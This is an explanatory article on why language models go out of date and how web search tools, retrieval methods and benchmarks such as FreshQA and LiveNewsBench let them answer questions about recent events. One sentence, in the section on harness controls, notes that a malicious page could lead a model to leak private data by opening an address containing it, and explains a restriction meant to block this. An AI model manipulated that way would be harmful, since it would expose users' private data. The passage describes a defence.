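# Web search as a substitute for retraining language models on new information

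## Why do language models go out of date?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. On its own, a model can recall only information from the text its developers trained it on, which ends at some date. People keep using the model for months or years afterwards, while the world changes. Training again on newer text is slow and expensive, so the companies behind the main chat products also let their models search the web for newer information.

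A language model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that are set during training, and larger models have many billions of them. Developers set them mainly in *pretraining*, the long first stage. Software breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and its crawler collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

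Nobody enters facts into a model one by one. They settle into the weights as a by-product of prediction, so a fact that thousands of pages repeat leaves a strong trace and a fact on a single page may leave none. The description in Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* is of knowledge that is "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

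After pretraining, a model is good at continuing documents but, as Anthropic notes in its documentation, poor at answering questions or following instructions. Developers correct this in *post-training*, where they fine-tune the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, whatever users type.

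A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to "working memory". The window includes what the user types, uploaded documents, and the results of any tools the model uses, including web pages. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, a window of a million tokens holds roughly 555,000 to 750,000 words, depending on the model. That is several long novels, but less than a ten-millionth of the text used to train GPT-6 Astra.

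### What goes stale

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so the most obvious gap in its knowledge is events after that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. xAI's Grok-4 declined 77% of the questions about events past the end of its knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, declined only 32% of them and usually answered the rest incorrectly.

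Facts that have changed are more troublesome, because the model has learned an answer that used to be right. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The model relied on higher American thresholds without expressing doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024. The wording of such a question doesn't show that it concerns recent events.

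A model can also keep giving old answers after it has learned the new ones. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which absorbed many local units into others. Models could often give the new arrangement when a question named the reform. When it did not, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time for one group of absorbed units. Part of the reason is probably the large amount of older text that describes the previous arrangement.

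A model also has no clock, so unless someone supplies the date, whatever it treats as "now" or "the latest" comes from its training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they also gave them the opening "In [year] there" and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more probable than "was". In 13 models straight from pretraining, the year implied by the verb fell on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. A line in the instructions giving a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. Telling a model today's date therefore usually corrects the date it states, but may leave much of its other behaviour tied to the period of its training data.

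### The first measurement of decay

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) were the first to measure how language models go out of date. They trained two copies of a model with 287 million weights, tiny by present standards, on equal amounts of text. One copy's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well each copy predicted other documents from those two years, a thousand for each month.

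The measure was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gave to each word that came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among 20 words. On the largest collection, English news, the out-of-date copy scored 21.33, 16% worse than the up-to-date copy's 18.38. The gap was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on abstracts of scientific papers. It widened steadily as the time since the end of training increased.

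The 16% difference depends partly on the model used for comparison, since more than a third of that model's news text came from the test years, against about 6% in the second news collection. The choice of comparison less easily explains why performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Using a larger model did not help, and a smaller model trained on recent text could beat one 60% larger trained without it.

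### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but Anthropic publishes two. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines the *reliable knowledge cutoff* as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the *training data cutoff* as the end of the broader range of data used in training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these dates are January 2025 and July 2025. A gap is expected because people keep writing about any given month for years, so when data collection stops, little has yet been written about the most recent months.

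A model's published cutoff may be the date up to which its knowledge is reliable or the later date at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives one date per model, which is the reliable date for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the training-data date for Claude Haiku 4.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. OpenAI gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, yet it collected some of the training data as late as August. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises forecasting researchers not to rely on these dates, because post-training data can include news from after the official cutoff. Developers publish the dates to warn users, and only the release date is a firm upper limit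 on what a model could have learned in training.

Researchers have tried to find out from a model's behaviour where its knowledge actually ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term *effective cutoff* for this date and defined it separately for each source of text. They took about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, collected a copy of each for every month from 2016 to 2023, and looked for the month whose copies a model predicted best. For the open RedPajama models, which were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, the best match was around 2019. Cheng and colleagues attributed the lag to the many old pages in a fresh crawl of the web, and to duplicate filters that miss older versions of an article when they differ slightly from the new one.

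Later audits instead test models on questions with search switched off and look for the date at which the answers get worse. Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm that finds sudden drops in a series of scores. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,000 four-option questions on Chinese and American financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li, Wan and colleagues fitted a curve that starts level, slopes down and levels off again, and took the first month at the low level as the cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 dated American facts, such as inflation figures and share prices, and excludes from the score every figure that a model could have got right by repeating the previous month's. Its cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between the model's earlier level and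 chance.

| Model | Developer's date | Date measured from answers | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2023 | mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | partial drop February 2023, collapse December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
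| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | February 2025 (reliable), July 2025 (training data) | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The measured dates fall both before and after the stated cutoffs, partly because the studies define the date differently. Li and colleagues use the month when accuracy reaches its lowest point, which comes later than the midpoint of the decline that Qian and colleagues use. The subject of the test questions also matters. The two dates for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart, most likely because one audit asked about widely reported news and the other about monthly economic figures, which far fewer pages repeat.

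A model's knowledge seems to fade gradually in the months before its cutoff, even when the measured cutoff matches the stated one. The measured boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls exactly on its reliable date, but that boundary is where the decline ends. The model's accuracy was 37% on facts from January 2025 and 27% on facts from February, on questions where guessing scores 25%. The accuracy of its successor, Haiku 5.5, began to fall on facts from October 2025 and reached its low level at June 2026, the month Anthropic states. These are small models and the questions are hard, so the decline may be gentler for other models or questions.

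Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI declares. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 76% of their scored facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. For many purposes, though, a rough date is enough. A detector of stale facts in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) worked nearly as well with a cutoff accurate only to within a year either way.

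### Four ways to bring a model up to date

Developers can pretrain a new model from scratch on more recent text. This updates everything at once but is the most expensive option. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the cost as the reason developers cannot do it often.

Developers can also continue pretraining an existing model on newer text. That costs less, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older knowledge and abilities. Pęzik and colleagues say major updates were rare because of this risk and because very large models were impractical to adapt. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a light version, training a model for a few steps on each new stretch of text as it arrived. Perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, while perplexity on all words barely changed.

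A narrower approach is to fine-tune the model on examples that contain the new facts, or to edit its weights directly. An editing method calculates a change to a small part of the weights that should alter one fact, such as who holds an office, without changing others.

The remaining way is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model new text when someone uses it. A user can paste in a document, or software can fetch one. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of all these methods, describes changing the weights as implicit knowledge expansion and fetching text as explicit knowledge expansion. Fetching also works for people without access to the weights, which includes nearly everyone who uses a commercial model.

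Lazaridou and colleagues found an early sign that this could work. When a word that was new since training first appeared in a test document, the old model's perplexity on it was 695. At the word's second appearance, perplexity fell to 76 without any change to the model's weights, provided that the first appearance was still in its context. When the first appearance was no longer in the context, perplexity was above 2,700. Copying a word is much easier than reasoning from a new fact, but the model could clearly use text that its training had not prepared it for.

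A model cannot fetch anything by itself. During a web search, the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it step by step, passes the model's query to a search engine and puts the results into the context window. The model interprets the new pages using its old weights, which the conversation does not change.

Training a model on new data adds facts and displaces old ones, changes which year the model treats as the present, and can teach skills, such as writing in a new programming language. Text in the context window can clearly add facts, though only for one conversation at a time. Whether search can replace retraining depends on how many of the other effects it can also produce.

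## How does a model with a search tool answer a question about recent events?

A model and its harness answer a question about last week's news in several rounds. In each round, the model writes either a request, such as a search query, or a final answer. After a request, the harness adds the result to the context window and the model writes again. Researchers call this *agentic search* when the model chooses its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search further.

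### One question from start to finish

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks who won the mayoral election in Port Ellery, an invented town, and by how many votes. The town voted on 29 November, seven months after the model's training cutoff. The table shows each step of the loop for this question. Its token counts are invented, except for the 2,500 tokens in each opened page, which is the length Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives for an average web page.

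| Step | What enters the context window | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness's instructions, with today's date and descriptions of a search tool and a page-opening tool | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | The user's question | 20 | 920 |
| 3 | The model's reasoning that the vote came after its training, and the query "Port Ellery mayoral election result 2026" | 80 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Eight search results, each with a title, address, date and short extract | 2,000 | 3,000 |
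| 5 | A request to open the top result, a newspaper report from election night | 70 | 3,070 |
| 6 | The report: Dana Whitlock leads by 212 votes, with postal votes still to count | 2,500 | 5,570 |
| 7 | A second query, "Port Ellery mayor final count postal votes December 2026" | 90 | 5,660 |
| 8 | Eight more results | 2,000 | 7,660 |
| 9 | A request to open the town council's notice of 3 December | 60 | 7,720 |
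| 10 | The notice: Whitlock won by 87 votes | 2,500 | 10,220 |
| 11 | The answer, with a link to the notice | 120 | 10,340 |

The model wrote 420 of these tokens. It ran five times, each time on everything in the window so far, so it processed 27,370 input tokens to produce a 120-token answer. Providers avoid repeating some of this work by storing intermediate results between runs. A simpler question needs less processing. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon with one search, reading 6,039 tokens and writing 931.

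At step 3 the model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for news, prices, scores and facts about people or organisations that may have changed. It answers directly when a question concerns settled science, established facts or text already in the conversation. Models don't always choose well, especially when nothing in the question's wording suggests the answer has changed.

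The model could have stopped at step 6, when it had a recent newspaper report with a name and a number. It continued because the report mentioned uncounted postal votes. A model that missed that phrase would have cited a real source for a margin of 212 that left those votes out. Anthropic says a model usually runs one to three searches for a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares several things.

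The software attaches sources to particular sentences in the final answer. Each of Claude's search citations includes the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the passage Claude relied on. OpenAI's search tool can also return a complete list of the pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages it cites.

### What the harness contributes

The harness supplies today's date, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that this corrects only part of a model's behaviour. The model could easily still write poor search queries. If it partly assumes it is still 2025, it may add "2025" to a query about the latest news, and the search engine will then return good matches for the wrong year.

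Some harnesses therefore repeat the date in the search tool's description. One such description gives the current year and requires the model to use it when searching for recent information. According to the description, if a user asks for the latest AI news in 2026, the model should search for "AI news 2026", not "AI news 2025". Software fills in the year from the computer's clock, so the instruction stays correct as long as the clock does. This requires no training, whereas changing the year that a model's weights imply would.

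A developer who uses Claude's search tool can cap the number of searches, restrict them to certain websites or exclude others, and supply the user's city to get local results. The developer can also instruct the model to search more or less readily. The harness lets Claude open only web addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results. Anthropic imposes this rule because whoever runs a site can see the addresses requested from it, so a malicious page could otherwise get the model to leak private data by opening an address that contains it.

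### How a search index finds pages

A search engine answers a query from an index it has built beforehand, not by searching the live web. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. Other software extracts the text, arranges it for fast lookup and records details such as the date. The crawler revisits pages to pick up changes, usually more often for a news site than for a page that rarely changes. The index therefore has its own cutoff, but that cutoff moves forward continually without retraining a model.

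Opening a page can give the model newer text than the search index holds, though not always. OpenAI's tool fetches live pages by default, but developers can restrict it to stored copies. The tool also uses live feeds for sport, weather and finance. Anthropic's page-opening tool keeps copies to save time, so Claude may read an outdated version of a page.

The older way to rank pages is to match words. The index lists the pages that contain each word. A standard formula, BM25, then scores each page by how often the query's words occur there. Rare words count more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long pages get no advantage merely for containing more words. This works well when the query and the page use the same terms, but a page about a "head of state" may not come up for a query about a "president".

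Matching by meaning uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Developers train the network so that a question and a passage that answers it receive similar lists, even when they share few words. The search software multiplies the question's list by each passage's list number by number, adds up the products, and ranks the passages with the highest totals first.

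Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built an index of this kind from a copy of Wikipedia dated December 2018. They cut the articles into 21 million pieces of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. Comparing a query with all 21 million would be slow, so their software links each embedding to others close to it and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the best match. This is much faster but misses some good passages. To add a new page, a developer only has to run it through the network once and insert the result. Replacing the network is much more work, because every embedding then needs recomputing. Lewis and colleagues therefore left the network that encodes passages unchanged, which did not noticeably hurt their results.

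Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, compared the two kinds of matching by training copies of one small model to search the same Wikipedia text. The model answered 35% of test questions correctly with word matching and 43% with embeddings, but only 38% when the embedding search used a faster, approximate method. Lewis and colleagues, however, found word matching slightly better for checking factual claims, at 75.1% against 74.5%, and suggested that this was because such claims centre on names.

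News is full of names, and word matching can find one that first appeared yesterday because it only compares letters. The network that computes embeddings has its own training cutoff and may handle an unfamiliar name badly. Commercial search engines generally combine word matching and embeddings with other signals, such as how recent a page is and how many sites link to it.

### From fixed retrieval to a model that browses

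Lewis and colleagues introduced the term *retrieval-augmented generation*. Their system turned a question into an embedding, found the pieces of Wikipedia that matched it best, and gave each piece, together with the question, to BART, a model with 400 million parameters. BART calculated the probability of each possible answer given each piece, and the system averaged these probabilities, giving more weight to pieces that matched the question better. On a set of real questions that people had typed into Google, it gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieving any text.

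The same paper contains an early test of search as a substitute for retraining. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They kept the model's weights the same throughout and changed only the index.

| Index | Correct on 2016 office-holders | Correct on 2018 office-holders |
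|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Swapping the index updated the answers by two years without any training. The facts were easy to look up, since Wikipedia states who holds most high offices, but about three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index. The system also searched only once for each question, and only in Wikipedia.

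In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a text-only web browser and let versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, control the search. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and part of the current page, and had to reply with one command from a short list. It could send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase on the page, save a quotation or stop. After stopping, it wrote its answer from the saved quotations and cited them.

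GPT-3 could not use a browser from pretraining alone because it did not know the commands. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions and trained the model to imitate them. They then collected about 21,500 judgements of which of two answers was better and used them to train a second model to score answers. The best version of the system produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. Most of the questions asked for explanations of the kind people request on Reddit, so the result has little bearing on questions about recent events. It did show that developers could teach a model to browse, although each new skill needed thousands of human examples.

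In 2022, most products built on language models had no web search. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that year that a writing assistant built on GPT-3 still named Donald Trump as the current president, more than a year after he had left office.

Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022) that a model could use web results with no extra training. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. Their software sent the user's question to Google word for word, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut them into six-sentence paragraphs. It then gave Gopher the 50 most relevant paragraphs one at a time, each after 15 worked examples of how to answer from evidence. Gopher wrote four answers for each paragraph, and a scoring step chose among the 200.

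Giving Gopher paragraphs from Google search results raised its share of exact answers from 25.8% to as much as 38.4% on questions that people had typed into Google. A version of the model with only 7 billion weights did better with five of these paragraphs than the full Gopher did without search results. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested the system on 80 questions about events after November 2020, when Gopher's training data ended. Search results raised the score from 15.8% to 22.4%, a gain of about five questions, but this was still below the system's 28.1% on questions from all periods.

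One weakness was that the software always used the question itself as the query. The 50 paragraphs contained the answer for 85% of simple questions, but for 55.5% of questions that combined several facts. One such question was how the mother of a named Ethiopian woman was related to the man who was emperor from 1930 to 1974. A person would look up the mother first, then use that result to write a second query about the emperor. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that models would have to learn how to search.

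### Search-R1: learning to search from right and wrong answers

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced human demonstrations with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries a task many times, and a program makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The models were small versions of Qwen2.5, whose weights Alibaba has published, and the search engine was an embedding index of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

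Each attempt starts with a short instruction that the model should reason first, may search whenever it lacks some knowledge, and should mark its queries and final answer in a set format. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses it, runs the search, and inserts the three best passages, up to 500 tokens in all. The model then continues. If it produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence instructing it to rethink. An attempt ends when the model answers or has taken four actions.

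The reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. The model gets no credit for a sensible query or a relevant page, and no penalty for extra searches. This keeps training simple because nobody has to judge each step, but a correct answer in different words scores zero. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues tried giving partial credit for finding a passage that contained the answer. In most cases this made the final results slightly worse, probably because the reward for correct answers already encourages useful queries.

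Fetched text causes a difficulty for this kind of training. An attempt is one long sequence of tokens, some of which the model wrote and some of which the search engine inserted. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats them all as the model's own choices. After a successful attempt, it would push the model to make the words of the Wikipedia passages more probable too, although the model had not chosen them. Search-R1 excludes those tokens with a *mask*:

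J = Σ I(t) · g(t) / Σ I(t)

J is the quantity that training is meant to increase, and the sums run over every token t in the attempt. I(t) is 1 for a token that the model wrote and 0 for one that the search engine inserted. g(t) is the training signal for a single token. In the main experiments, it multiplies how much better the attempt went than a second network had predicted by how much more probable the token has become since the attempt. The method limits the credit for any change in probability beyond 20%, so that a single lucky attempt cannot change the model too much.

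The fetched passages still affect what the model writes next, but a mask keeps training from directly rewarding the model for reproducing them. Across seven sets of questions, the model with 7 billion weights averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, where 1 would mean an exact answer to every question. Only two of the seven sets supplied training examples.

| Method, with the same 7-billion-weight model | Who decides on searches | Average score |
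|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no search | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | no search | 0.276 |
| Instructions to search while reasoning, without training (*Search-o1*) | the model | 0.206 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | one fixed search | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 | the model, after training | 0.431 |

In the table, a small model that had not been trained to search did worse when it ran its own searches than when it received the results of a single fixed search. After training, the model that ran its own searches did best by a wide margin. Its gain over fixed retrieval was larger at 14 billion weights than at 3 billion.

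One test question asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained with reinforcement learning but without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume and found Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace, found McComb, Mississippi, and ran one more search on McComb before answering. Nobody had shown Search-R1 how to split a question into steps or check a result. It searched more as training went on because attempts with good searches were more likely to end in a correct answer.

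The quality of the search engine used in training also affected how often the model searched. When Jin and colleagues replaced it with one that returned random passages, the model soon learned not to search. With word matching, which found less, it learned to search more often. *ReSearch* (2025), by another group working at the same time, also used reinforcement learning to train models to combine reasoning with search, without example reasoning steps to copy.

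Every fact in Search-R1's index dated from 2018 or earlier, so its scores alone don't measure how well a model answers questions about recent events. In a follow-up study that came closer to testing this, Jin and colleagues connected models trained only on the frozen Wikipedia index to live Google Search, with no further training. On a sample of short factual questions, one model's share of correct answers rose from 27% with the Wikipedia index to 60% with Google. On a set of questions that need several steps, it rose from 42% to 56%. On graduate-level science questions it hardly changed, at about 29%, which suggests that those questions depend more on reasoning than on finding a page.

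These were not questions about new events either, and much of the gain probably came from Google's wider coverage. The results still show that a model can learn to search on one collection of text and then use the skill on another. Developers need to train the skill only once, and the model can then get facts from whatever index it is connected to at the time. Better training may still improve it, but the skill does not go out of date just because time passes, as a list of office-holders does.

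### The search tools of 2026

The search tools that AI companies now sell resemble WebGPT's browser in their basic actions. OpenAI's can search, open a page and find a phrase within it. In OpenAI's quick mode, the model sends the user's query to the search tool and answers from the top results, much as Lazaridou and colleagues' system did. In its agentic mode, the model searches as part of its reasoning and decides when to stop. For longer work, its deep research mode can run for several minutes and consult hundreds of sources.

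Control over searching has moved from the surrounding software to the model. An earlier version of Google's search tool for Gemini gave each request a score between 0 and 1 for how much a search was likely to help, and searched only if the score passed a threshold, normally 0.3. Google says that in the current version, the model itself decides whether to search and writes one or more queries.

Newer tools also reduce how much of the context window fetched text takes up. A long documentation page can take 25,000 tokens and a research paper 125,000, most of them irrelevant to the question. Since February 2026, Claude has been able to write a short program that filters search results and pages before they enter the window. For the mayoral election, the program might keep only the paragraphs that mention the count, which would reduce each 2,500-token page to a few hundred tokens. However, the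 program may discard relevant text, which Claude would then never see.

The companies' documentation explains how to use these tools but not how the companies trained their models to search. The training probably includes reinforcement learning on the outcome of searches, as in Search-R1. It is clearer that the model and the search index are separate, because Google lists the same search tool for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, and for Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest current model. Both can receive the same page about an event that happened this morning. Any difference between their answers comes from the queries they write, how well they read the results, and their older knowledge.

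## How often are search-assisted answers about recent events correct?

In tests from 2026, leading models with a search tool correctly answered roughly 80% to 95% of short factual questions about recent news. Without search, most scored far lower. Accuracy drops when a question combines several facts or contains a mistake. It can also drop when the right answer depends on a recent change the user doesn't mention.

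Researchers measure this with *benchmarks*, sets of questions whose answers they already know. A benchmark for recent events has to ask about facts that the models did not learn in training, so it becomes less useful as developers release newer models that may have learned those facts.

### FreshQA

FreshQA, an early benchmark from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), contains 600 questions of four types.

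| Type | How the answer behaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never changes | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? |
| Slow-changing | Changes over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? |
| Fast-changing | Changes within a year or less | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently? |
| False-premise | The question contains an error that the model must point out | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? (Officials did not let him play.) |

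Vu and colleagues graded the answers by hand, making more than 50,000 judgements. Relaxed grading gave credit if the main answer was right. Strict grading also required every other claim in the response to be true and up to date. When two of the researchers separately graded the same 100 answers, they agreed on 99% under relaxed grading and 96% under strict.

In April 2023, the best scores for models without search were 46.4% under relaxed grading and 32.0% under strict grading. GPT-4, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021, scored no higher than 15% on questions about fast-changing or recent facts, and it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones.

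Like Lazaridou and colleagues, Vu and colleagues then gave models Google results and a few worked examples. They supplied the results together, in date order and with their sources and dates, and the examples showed how to reason from the results to the most recent answer. This raised GPT-4's score by 32.6 percentage points under relaxed grading and 49.0 points under strict grading, with no training. The gain was probably larger under strict grading because GPT-4 without search often warned that its answer might be out of date, and strict grading accepted such an answer only if the fact had clearly not changed.

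FreshQA no longer shows how much search contributes, because recent models can answer most of its questions without searching. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that with search switched off, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA questions correctly, GPT-5.2 72.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 70.8%. Even on the fast-changing questions, these three models from late 2025 scored between 43% and 47%.

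Vu and colleagues update FreshQA's answers but not its questions, and most of the answers change slowly, so a newer model has usually learned them in training. A model can also be right by repeating an old answer. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when Vu and colleagues wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could have named it without knowing about the later award.

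### LiveNewsBench

Zhang and colleagues built LiveNewsBench to avoid this problem by writing new questions from recent news. For each event in Wikipedia's archive of current events, their software searches about 100 news outlets for articles published between 3 days before the event and 11 days after it, and keeps about five relevant ones. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that needs facts from more than one of the articles and has a short answer that should not change later.

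Next, GPT-5.1 answers its own question again from the same articles, and the software discards the question if the two answers differ. The version that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026 has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025. One of the researchers reviewed questions that had passed the automatic checks until 200 were accepted, rejecting about 15% of those reviewed. An outside researcher repeated the review on 100 questions and reached the same verdict on 92.

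Closed-book scores on the 200 checked questions ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, to 21.5% for GPT-5.2. Some correct answers were educated guesses. When asked which American agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers, several models inferred from the CIA's history that it was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 13 models with search in their own harness, which gave every model the same search engine and let it open up to five pages. The standard limit was five searches, but they also tried one, three and seven. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

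| Model | Closed-book | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.5 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0 | 62.5 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 29.5 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
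| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 29.5 |

With five searches, scores ranged from 11% for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 84.5% for DeepSeek. Qwen3 8B, with only 8 billion weights, scored more than twice as high with search as GPT-5.2 did without it.

Most of the gain came between the first search and the third, as expected for questions that need several articles. But part of it came about because models with published weights often broke the rule that allowed only one search, and the harness counted malformed replies as failures. This is probably why Kimi K2 Thinking did worse with one search than with none. Even at the standard limit, it wrote its search requests in the wrong format on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

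Every model scored higher with a limit of seven searches than with a limit of one, but some scores fell as the limit increased. Zhang and colleagues still describe the gains from a larger limit as consistent. With 200 questions, chance alone can move a score by five or six points in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from 82% to 67% is too large to be due to chance alone, and they don't explain it.

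Search can make up for most of the difference in how much models know about recent events. In August 2026, Braintrust, which makes software for testing AI systems, ran four newer models on 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions, including some that nobody had checked by hand. According to Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), the models scored from 2.8% (GLM-5.2) to 50.7% (GPT-5.6 Terra) without search. When all four used the same search service, they scored between 79.2% and 84.8%.

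GPT-5.6 Terra's high score without search shows that LiveNewsBench is ageing as FreshQA did. The events were 8 to 16 months old when the model was tested, and its training data probably included some of them. Without search, it correctly answered 64% of questions about May 2025 and 34% of those about December 2025. With search, it scored between 80% and 87% for every month. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the questions every three months.

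Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the benchmark. One question asks how many seats a Dutch party gained. Every search setup found that the party went from three seats to seven, a gain of four, but the expected answer is three. The models' true accuracy is therefore probably a little higher than their scores. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### The same model in different harnesses

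Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the models on the same questions using the search services that the models' makers sell. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 74% in the shared harness to 90% with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's.

A score for "GPT-5.2 with search" or "Claude with search" therefore describes a combination of model, search engine and instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions, the search engine, the number of searches and the model's familiarity with the tools may explain the difference. They could not separate these causes because they could not see enough of the commercial services and did not control how many searches those services made.

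Instructions alone can change how often a model searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 user requests. OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web in response to 634 of them under its usual instructions and 478 under instructions written for another GPT model. Differences between the models mattered more, since GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 140 under its own instructions.

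Other comparisons found smaller differences between search services. In *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), five older models averaged 56.4% on FreshQA without search, 72.6% with their makers' own search, and 67% to 68% with two outside services. The researchers work at the delivery company DoorDash and built the software that connected the outside services, so they had no obvious reason to favour the makers' search. On a benchmark of short factual questions that does not focus on recent events, the better outside service came within two points of the makers' search. The makers' search may have had a larger lead on FreshQA because its indexes were fresher.

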